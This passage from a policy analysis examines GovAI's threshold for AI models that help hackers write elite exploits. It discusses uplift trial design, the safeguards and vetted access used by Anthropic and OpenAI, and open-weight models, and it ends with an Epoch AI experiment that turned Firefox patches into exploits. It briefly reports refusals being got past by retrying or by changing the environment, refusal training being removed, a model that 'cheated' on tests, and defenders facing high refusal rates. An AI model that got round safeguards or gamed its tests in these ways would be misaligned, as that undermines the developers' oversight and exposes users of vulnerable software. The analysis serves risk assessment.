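Finally, nobody defends the targets in these tests. An ExploitGym agent can crash and restart its target any number of times, whereas repeated crashes on a real company's servers might alert someone. The UK's AI Security Institute raised the same problem with its own simulated networks. Sol completed a 32-step attack on one of them in seven of ten attempts, but the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access. Astra's growing skill did not extend to avoiding detection. It averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, and Sol averaged 51%.

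This matters less for exploit development than for most hacking because, as Heelan argued, attackers can practise on their own copy of the software. Defenders become important once a worm is spreading.

### The forecasts

The median expert in GovAI's survey predicted that models would reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would meet the threshold if its developer released it openly and without safeguards, though they have not studied Mythos Preview's exploit-writing in depth.

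Events since then support an earlier date. In May 2026, the best model fully exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. By September, another model had a perfect score. Part of that score may have come from memory, but the same model had also broken out of a hardened browser using flaws it had to find itself. Each round of GovAI's survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, though, so the median forecasts were not very precise.

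But the forecasts concern people with access to a model, and the tests measure models working alone. A person could supply the judgement that Sol lacked, in which case models are closer to the threshold than the tests suggest. However, OpenAI's experts chose Astra's targets, set up its tools and confirmed that its exploits worked, which a moderately skilled hacker might do less well. Such a hacker might also be unable to pay for 41 hours of work by up to 64 agents, since GovAI assumes a budget of no more than $10,000 even for the hacker's best operation.

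## How could a study with human participants test the bar?

GovAI worded its threshold as the result of a study in which TA2 actors (lone hackers of moderate skill) work full time for three months. Published hacking trials have been far shorter and easier, but they give a good idea of what the full study would involve and where it might go wrong.

### Finding the hackers

Many of the people GovAI worries about are criminals, who are unlikely to volunteer. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies. Researchers who study misuse have to rely on stand-ins such as students or security professionals, whose motives differ from those of real attackers. Over three months, that difference could matter a lot, because someone hoping to sell an exploit for a million dollars may keep going long after a paid volunteer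 has given up. The organisers could offer a large prize, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests in chemistry and biology, warns that bonuses also tempt participants to break the rules.

Screening needs a minimum and a maximum level of skill. Applicants might have to exploit an easy practice program to qualify. Specialists in exploit development would be excluded because their success would reveal little about ordinary hackers. Screening also shrinks the pool quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that invited over 7,000 people, mostly through universities and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and the organisers had 527 usable teams at the end. A study of hackers would probably lose a larger share, since few people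 with good security jobs can leave them for three months.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The organisers could train everyone beforehand and divide experienced users evenly between the groups.

### Running the comparison

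The organisers would assign participants at random to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest AI users might also be the best hackers, and their skill could be mistaken for the model's help. The control group would also show how many participants could write an elite exploit unaided. Survey respondents thought that at most 0.5% of TA2 actors could, but that figure is a guess, and people selected for their skill and paid to work full time might do better.

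It would be hard to keep the control group away from AI for three months. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants could use a chatbot at home. One interviewee pointed out that control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Undetected cheating would make the model look less useful than it is. Other interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to cheating.

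The group with AI needs to use the same version of the model throughout. Developers can change a model or its filters without telling anyone, and an interviewee who was planning a cyber study had noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. Participants will know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try, but the people scoring the exploits don't need to know.

The most realistic target is current software that runs on more than 10 million systems, installed on isolated machines. But anyone who succeeded would have created a real elite zero-day. An outdated release is safer, but the model may have learned about its flaws in training, and participants could look them up. A program written for the study avoids both problems but may be much easier to attack than a phone's messaging app. The best compromise is probably a release whose flaws became public after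 the model's training data ended, with access to write-ups of those flaws blocked. Participants should also have several targets to choose from, because a real attacker would pick the weakest one.

Independent scorers would run each exploit on a fresh copy of the target and check it against GovAI's definition. They would have to decide in advance how reliable an exploit must be and which products count as having 10 million vulnerable systems.

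A flaw in an old release may still exist in the current one, as the PHP flaws did for a decade. Participants would therefore have to agree to give the organisers everything they found, and the organisers would report any live flaw privately to the vendor. The organisers might have to delay publishing some results until a patch was available.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 5% of hackers succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

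n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 25%, p₂ is 5% and p is their average, 15%. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its "power"). The result is

n = (0.99 + 0.41)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 49.

Two groups of 49 people working for three months would put in 294 person-months, or more than 24 years, of work. At the $182,000 a year, including overheads, that Halstead and Righetti assumed for an NSA analyst, this would cost about $4.5 million, excluding computing. A common correction for small numbers of successes raises each group to 59 people. If a fifth of participants dropped out, each group would need to start with about 74.

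Even this study would only show that AI helps. It is harder to show that at least 25% of hackers succeed with it. If 5 out of 20 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, so the true share could be far below the bar or almost twice as high. With 49 people in the AI group, at least 19 (39%) would have to succeed for the interval to exclude every value below 25%.

| What the study should show | People needed | Person-months |
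|---|---|---|
| AI raises success from 5% to 25% | 98, half of them without AI | 294 |
| The share is above 25%, if it is really 40% | 71 with AI | 213 |
| The share to within 10 points, if it is near 25% | About 72 with AI | 216 |
| The share to within 5 points, if it is near 25% | About 288 with AI | 864 |
| The share is below 25%, if nobody succeeds | 13 with AI | 39 |

Showing that a weak model falls short takes far fewer participants. If 13 people try and none succeeds, the upper end of the interval is just under 25%. But a model can be dangerous without meeting the bar. If none of 49 people succeeded, the true share could still be as high as 7%, which would be 700 to 7,000 people on the survey's estimate of the number of TA2 actors.

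Difficult tasks may also produce very few successes to compare. In the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Only about nine finished the series, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with just the internet. Scoring intermediate steps, such as finding a usable flaw or getting past one mitigation, would give more information, although someone who completed most of the steps might still be unable to finish the exploit.

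### What the hacking trials found

The most relevant trial is one RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026 and published in May 2026. RAND assigned 157 people to challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and gave about half of them access to AI. The challenges formed three complete attack chains. Participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

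RAND found little evidence that AI helped people complete an entire attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but these estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND thinks this may be because AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue.

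These results are weak evidence that the models were harmless. A study needs about 74 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point rise, such as from 10% to 28%. RAND's whole trial had only slightly more than that in each group, and only some of them were novices. Refusals may also have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

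Participants also had only eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). GovAI's threshold allows about 500 hours, and its hackers would probably use agents, which can run commands and test their own work. In the follow-up, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

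The follow-up changed both the models and the tools, so it isn't clear which mattered more. One model also benefited from progress that another model had already made on the same target. Testers therefore need to reset the target completely before each attempt, or a later participant could get credit for an earlier one's work.

Other trials suggest the benefit of AI depends heavily on a person's skill. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes an experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The 24 experts and 24 novices each solved one challenge with AI and another without it. AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand the program, but experts didn't improve significantly. In about 20% of sessions, participants pursued false leads from the AI, such as flaws that didn't exist, which made them take up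 to twice as long.

Testing each participant both with and without AI gets more information from each person. This design would work badly for GovAI's threshold, because everyone would have to take part for six months, and whatever they learned with AI would help them when they later worked without it.

Competitions have many more participants but no random assignment. In the 72-hour NeuroGrid contest, 73% of the 120 AI-agent teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams chose whether to compete with an AI agent, and those able to set one up may have been more skilled to begin with. Hack The Box, which hosted the contest, reported that the AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty tasks, at a factor of 3.89, and fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of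 teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

### Shorter tasks, easier targets and expert judgement

A two-week study with the same 98 people would take about 50 person-months instead of 294, but few of them would succeed in that time. If the chance of success were the same every week, a 25% chance over 13 weeks would mean about 2% a week, and only two of the 49 people with AI would succeed in the first two weeks. In practice there might be even fewer, because participants would spend the early weeks learning about the target.

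The organisers could get more successes by making the targets easier, either by supplying a known flaw or by switching off some mitigations. They would then have to estimate how many of the participants who succeeded could also write an elite exploit. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview repeated fewer than a third of its successes when the testers switched the mitigations on. People working with a model might do better or worse, so a small group should still attempt the full task.

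Experts could instead read records of a model's attempts and judge whether a moderately skilled hacker could have supplied what was missing. This is quick and can be repeated for every new model. But experts may find it hard to imagine what someone less skilled would miss, and the experts in GovAI's survey seem to have underestimated how quickly models would improve. Even simpler judgements are uncertain. UK AISI estimates how long its test tasks take human experts, but it has timed people on just over a third of them. It relies on expert estimates for the rest and says these could be too high or too low.

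### What a model's solo performance implies

A human study may be unnecessary if a model can build elite exploits alone at a cost hackers can afford. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of success. A hacker who can pay for 15 independent runs then has a 26% chance of at least one success. A TA2 actor has a budget of $10,000, so the model would meet the bar if each run cost less than about $670. The hacker would have to set up the target and the agent but wouldn't need to write any of the exploit.

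This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they may not be. It also treats hackers' results as independent, although the hackers would all be using the same model. Once the model can do the job alone, nearly every hacker who can afford it might succeed, so the share of hackers who succeed could jump from almost nothing to well over 25%.

Models can already write some exploits in much less than the three months in GovAI's definition. Mythos wrote eight distinct exploits for recently patched flaws in the Windows kernel, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic used them for privilege escalation, so they weren't elite exploits. Heelan expects attackers to be limited by how much AI output they can generate over time, rather than by how many hackers they employ. If he is right, the cost of an exploit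 will be a more useful measure than the share of people who can write one.

Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remote code execution flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This account is closer to GovAI's question than a benchmark score is, but Anthropic doesn't report how often such attempts failed. Its engineers may also have had more computing power and better advice than a lone hacker would.

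Failure is much harder to interpret, because a person might make up for the model's weaknesses. A person can also get in the way, as in the reverse-engineering trial, where participants faced false leads and had to decide which suggestions to trust. Testers could measure both effects by also running the model alone on the same targets. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) used a similar set-up at a university contest, where 41 people worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges.

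It makes sense to run the autonomous test first. If the model reliably produces elite exploits within a hacker's budget, it meets the bar and the developer doesn't need a human study. If it can't even find a promising flaw, a trial with about a dozen people may be enough to confirm that it is below the bar. The full study is most useful for a model that gets partway through realistic exploits and then stalls.

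### Ethical limits and outdated results

If a quarter of the AI group succeeded, the study would leave the organisers with about 12 working elite exploits, and brokers would pay at least $1 million for each. The organisers could vet everyone, keep all the work on isolated machines and stop early once the result was clear, if their statistical plan allowed it. But participants would still go home knowing how to make more exploits. That risk would be hard to justify if an autonomous test could answer the question.

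The model is also a hazard. After incidents in its own cyber tests, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards. An independent research group might struggle to meet such requirements with 49 people using a model for three months. If the developer ran the study itself, security might be better, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt the result.

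By the time the study finished, the model it tested might no longer be the best available. RAND published its human trial eight months after the experiment began, and by then newer agents could already solve all the challenges. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to the far stronger Mythos Preview in only two months. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't simply rerun a human study on a new model, because they have to recruit new participants.

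A positive result would stay useful for longer than a negative one. If hackers met the bar with an older model, they could probably meet it with a stronger one, unless its safeguards stopped them or the targets had become harder to exploit. A negative result could be out of date as soon as the next model appeared.

Researchers can still reuse some of the human data. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on the two challenges from the reverse-engineering trial, using the same scoring system. Working alone, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point out of seven of the best human group on both challenges. A study of elite exploits could likewise reuse its control group's results when testing later models, as long as the targets and the hackers' ordinary tools hadn't changed much. This would roughly halve the number of new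 participants.

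## How should the bar be applied to a model with safeguards?

GovAI's definition concerns what hackers can do with "access to frontier AI models", which could mean access to the model with its safeguards switched off, or to the product as the developer offers it, with its refusals and monitoring. On the first reading, the bar measures what the model can do. A strong model with good safeguards could be far above the bar on that reading and far below it on the second.

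Halstead and Righetti apply the bar both to models as released, with their safeguards, and to unrestricted models. They think no model has met the bar because nobody has publicly released Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, which treats the bar as applying to released models. But their survey asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk once a model had met the bar, and this makes sense only if the bar describes the unrestricted model. If a quarter of hackers were succeeding despite the safeguards, the safeguards would not be achieving much. The survey's description of the safeguards policy also applied safeguards to the models in the hypothetical study. This made it unclear which version of the model the bar described, so respondents may have answered slightly different questions.

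### Why both readings matter

A developer that tested only the product, with its safeguards on, could reason in a circle. Suppose its policy requires safeguards for any model that crosses the bar. If it adds them to a dangerous model and few hackers succeed, the product stays below the bar. The policy then no longer requires the safeguards, even though the product would cross the bar without them. The developer would also have no obvious reason to protect the model from theft. OpenAI avoids this problem by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

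But a test of the unrestricted model gives the same result whether the developer publishes the model or keeps it private. To judge whether the safeguards are good enough, the developer also has to estimate how many people could still succeed with the product.

Suppose unrestricted access would enable 40% of TA2 actors to write elite exploits, and safeguards stop nine in ten of those people. The share who still succeed is

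40% × (1 − 90%) = 4%.

This is well below 25%. However, if there are 10,000 to 100,000 TA2 actors, 4% is 400 to 4,000 people.

The calculation works only if the 90% applies to the hackers who would otherwise have succeeded. A developer is more likely to measure it on a broader group, and people who are good at writing exploits with AI may also be better than average at getting past safeguards. If the safeguards stopped only 80% of the would-be successful hackers, 8% of TA2 actors would still succeed, or 800 to 8,000 people. The measured rate could also be too low. Someone close to finishing an elite exploit may have to make requests that are more obviously harmful, so the safeguards might catch serious projects more often than casual ones.

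One hacker's success may also depend on another's, because a person who finds a way around the safeguards can share it. A 90% stop rate could mean that the safeguards reliably stop nine people in ten, or that there is a 10% chance of a widely shared method that lets everyone past them. The average success rate is 4% in both cases, but in the second, usually nobody can succeed, and occasionally 4,000 to 40,000 people can. When that happened, the product would be over the bar until the developer fixed the problem. The steady 4% may still be worse, since it always leaves hundreds of capable people.

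Therefore, 25% is much too high for judging a product, and GovAI never claimed that any smaller share was acceptable. Safeguards would have to stop more than 99.97% of 4,000 capable hackers to leave fewer than one, and it is hard to see how any developer could demonstrate that. Most capable hackers wouldn't want to release a destructive worm, though. If one in 1,000 did, the unrestricted model in this example would enable 4 to 40 such people and the safeguarded product 0.4 to 4. A developer needs a separate limit for this remaining risk, based on how much expected harm it decides to accept.

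### The three release policies in GovAI's survey

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare three policies for a model that meets the bar.

Under the first, the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) with no safeguards, and anyone can download and modify them. This was the survey's default.

Under the second, users can reach the model only through the company's servers, and the company trains it to refuse requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. The survey also specified that five testers working full time for a week can't find a universal jailbreak (a method that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics), but that ten testers working for two months find at least one. The company aims to fix any new universal jailbreak within two weeks.

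The third policy gives defenders a head start. For four months, the public can use only the safeguarded model, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters use a version without cyber safeguards. The developer then releases the weights openly.

Eight experts and 13 superforecasters estimated how the second and third policies would change the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. The median respondent in each group thought both policies would reduce the risk compared with open release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the effect, and some thought it would be small.

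Even a small relative effect could matter, because the forecasters started from a high risk. The median expert put the chance of such a worm in 2026 at 41% if a model met the bar, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. Those figures were 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without further AI progress, which implies baselines of about 12% and 5%. Safeguards can at best remove the risk that AI adds, so perfect ones would cut the total by roughly 70%. The head start could in principle reduce the risk further, because defenders might use it to fix flaws that attackers would have found without AI.

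Respondents expected refusals and similar safeguards to matter most for TA1 and TA2 actors, and thought more sophisticated groups could get around them. Some noted that a company can look for suspicious patterns when all use of the model goes through its servers, but would struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. Many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, remove the safety training and sell elite exploits as a service. A lone hacker could then buy an exploit without using the model.

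The second policy probably looked better in the survey than it would now. Respondents had to assume that open-weight models would be no better in 2026 than in August 2024, which turned out to be wrong.

The main objection to the head start was that four months might be too short, because defenders have so much software to protect and may not know which flaws to fix first. Some respondents also thought the eventual open release would cancel most of the benefit. A rough calculation supports the worry about time. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the critical flaws that Google's Project Zero reported in 2021, and Halstead and Righetti think users might take between two weeks and three months to install 90% of patches. If installation took three months, many machines would still be exposed to a flaw found on the first day when the model was openly released. If it took two weeks, defenders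 would have about eight weeks to find flaws. AI should help vendors fix flaws faster, but it will probably do less to make users install updates.

### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40. Halstead and Righetti put it at roughly 150.

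In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 can block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days.

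The US government soon restricted exports of both models, and Anthropic suspended Fable for all users. SC Media reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added further safeguards. On 1 September, Anthropic released the models' successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as two configurations of one model. Vetted individuals as well as organisations can now get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

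The choice of reading matters for these pairs. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so testing the unrestricted model gives one result for both, while testing the products could give two very different results.

Restricting who can use a model is also different from training it to refuse. R&D World reports that Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, found that Mythos Preview refused to write a proof of concept against live systems but complied after an unrelated change to its environment. Those refusals were too inconsistent to rely on, so most of the protection probably came from limiting who could use the model.

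### How OpenAI vets users

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. In April 2026 it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, with stricter checks for more capable tools. In August it added two tiers, Blue and Red, to Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could contribute to wider security. Approved users must also secure their accounts, accept monitoring and keep to authorised work, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

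In September, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour. But OpenAI now lists Astra with its standard safeguards for Blue users and reduces the model's refusals only for Red users, who need separate approval.

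The newest restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to attack, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI released it in November to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity checks and closer monitoring of risky requests. OpenAI claims GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, testing an unrestricted Astra would understate what an attacker could do with OpenAI's best model.

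The table shows who could use the strongest models from both companies in November 2026.

| Product | Who can use it | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The general public | Block some tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted individuals and organisations | More permissive |
| GPT-6 Astra, including on Daybreak Blue | Ordinary customers and approved defenders | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra on Daybreak Red | Users with stronger verification and a separate approval | Fewer refusals |
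| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red customers, with a further approval | Built for authorised attacks, with extra checks and monitoring |

Both companies have in effect combined two of GovAI's policies. The public gets a safeguarded product, as in the second policy, and vetted defenders get a less restricted one, as in the third, but neither company has committed to releasing the weights after four months. GovAI didn't ask about this combination, which seems likely to be better than either policy alone because defenders keep their advantage for longer and attackers don't get the unrestricted model at a fixed date.

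Vetted access still adds some risk. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 5,000 people had nearly unrestricted access and one in 1,000 misused it or lost control of their account, that would be five people, far fewer than the 400 to 4,000 in the earlier example. Leaks from a well-run vetting programme could therefore matter less than weak safeguards on the public product. But the people who pass the checks are likely to be more skilled than an average TA2 actor, so each failure could be more serious.

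Tight vetting also hinders defenders. Many have faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI has responded partly by bringing in more defenders. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). By November its users included NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team used several companies' models to review 27 software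 projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. OpenAI has also begun offering automated tools that test web applications and prepare patches. The testing tool works in isolated environments, and a review system controls which targets its agents can reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). This could let a company benefit from a strong model without giving its staff unrestricted access.

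### What would show that safeguards are adequate

A low misuse rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that safeguards work, since most users never try to write an exploit. The figure of under 5% for Fable 5 measures how often the safeguards step in, not how many harmful requests they miss.

Tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards are more useful. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran internal tests and a bug bounty, in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to SecurityWeek. GovAI's hypothetical safeguards withstood about 200 hours of work by five testers but failed within about 3,500 hours of work by ten. Fable 5's bug bounty was therefore longer than the test GovAI's safeguards withstood, but shorter than the one that defeated them.

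Real attackers could spend far more time than the testers. If one in a hundred of 10,000 TA2 actors tried for a 40-hour week, they would put in 4,000 hours. They would also have more to gain, because the reward of up to $15,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak in GovAI's scenario is a small fraction of the price of an elite exploit. And a hacker needs only enough help to finish one project, not a method that works on every topic. Testers should therefore try to complete realistic exploit work with the product and compare the result with what the same model achieves with its safeguards off.

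A study with human participants could make the same comparison, but it would have to be very large to show that the remaining risk is small. Even if nobody in a group of 91 succeeded with the safeguarded product, the 95% confidence interval would only just exclude a true success rate of 4%. Excluding 1% would take 368 people and about 92 person-years of work. Participants would also need to be allowed to use other public models and tools, as real hackers would. Developers will probably have to rely mainly on adversarial testing and use a smaller human study to check for large failures.

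The evidence also has to cover what happens after release. If a developer's target for fixing a jailbreak is two weeks, a capable model could do a lot of harm in that time. Two weeks is short compared with three months of work by a hacker, but models can already write some exploits in hours. Monitoring has to detect slow projects as well as sudden ones. If Anthropic deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days, it could struggle to recognise a three-month project whose individual requests look harmless. For vetted access, a developer should be able to show how often its checks reject suspicious applicants and how quickly it notices a stolen account.

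All of this assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers. Someone with the model's weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access. Panellists quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) treated weight theft as a geopolitical risk, partly because so many different groups could adapt a stolen model.

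A small chance of theft can outweigh everything else. In the example where 40% of TA2 actors could succeed with the unrestricted model and 4% with the product, suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves steal the weights and make them public. The expected share becomes

(0.9 × 4%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 7.6%,

and more than half of it comes from theft. A state that stole the model for its own use would probably not share it, which would make the figure lower.

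GovAI's safeguards policy assumed security at level 2 on a scale developed by RAND. A company at this level encrypts the weights, keeps them only on servers and has a security team on call around the clock. That should stop most lone hackers and opportunistic attacks by capable groups, but RAND doesn't expect it to stop a determined attack by such a group, let alone a state. An unrestricted model that crosses the bar would be very valuable to those attackers. A developer that relies on safeguards to keep its product below the bar therefore needs security above level 2 before the model is finished.

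## How should the bar be applied to a model released with open weights?

For a model with open weights, both readings of GovAI's bar give almost the same answer, because hackers can soon remove the safeguards. The developer also has to judge the model correctly before release, because it can't take the weights back.

### Why a test before release needs a margin

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the model and run it on private machines. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

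A published model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but users can weaken them. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so that it refused less and still did most normal tasks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a task, AISI got past the refusal without altering the model, by trying again a few times.

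A model can also become more capable after release, because other people can train it further or build better tools for it. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that, by Z.ai's figures, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two models came out about two months apart. A lone hacker couldn't pay for training on that scale, but another company could, and if it published the result, any hacker could use it.

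A developer therefore needs to leave a margin below the bar. Suppose a study before release finds that hackers working with the model complete each of four steps in an exploit chain half the time. About 6% of them finish the chain, far below GovAI's 25%. If later training and tools raised the chance at each step to 71%, just over 25% would finish. A developer that thought such a gain plausible should treat 6% as its limit. If nobody in the study succeeds, ruling out a true share of 6% takes 60 participants, compared with 13 for 25%.

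The developer can reduce the margin it needs by doing some of the later work itself before testing the model, such as removing the refusals and training it specifically for exploit work, but it still can't test tools that nobody has built yet.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far the best open models lagged behind closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that performed about equally well. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. On a simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

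In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry found a gap of six to seven months using the organization's Cyber ECI. This index combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, according to notes on the website jc-aiwiki. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models.

The two estimates overlap, and several differences could explain why they don't match exactly. Epoch AI's leading open model was newer than AISI's. Epoch AI's index also concentrates on exploit writing, where Mythos Preview brought a large jump in April, so open models had further to catch up. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Barry's finding by counting back from late October. That would put the matching closed models in March or April, only four or five months before GLM-5.3 came out.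 Epoch AI's index is probably the more relevant measure for GovAI's bar because it focuses on exploits.

Individual tests give a wider range. Kumari reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 wrote full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview, which was four months older, did so in 56. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 scenarios in Irregular's simulated attacks, which was still the best result for an open model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in a closed model eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

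These estimates could be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that were also true of cyber tests, Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months would become about a year. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that its July result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

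How far open models trail in general ability is an unreliable guide to how far they trail in cyber ability. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

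A gap in months doesn't show what an attacker could do with an open model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on the patch gap in Firefox, which has about 200 million users. The patch gap is the time between Mozilla publishing a security fix in Firefox's source code and shipping the version that contains it. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to work out which changes fix security flaws.

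According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version came out. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. Without further help, it had to recognise the security fixes, choose which flaws to use and decide how to chain them. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

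GLM-5.3 achieved this against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. A TA2 actor with $10,000 could afford the $1,000 for an attack, but would also have to do some of the preparation.

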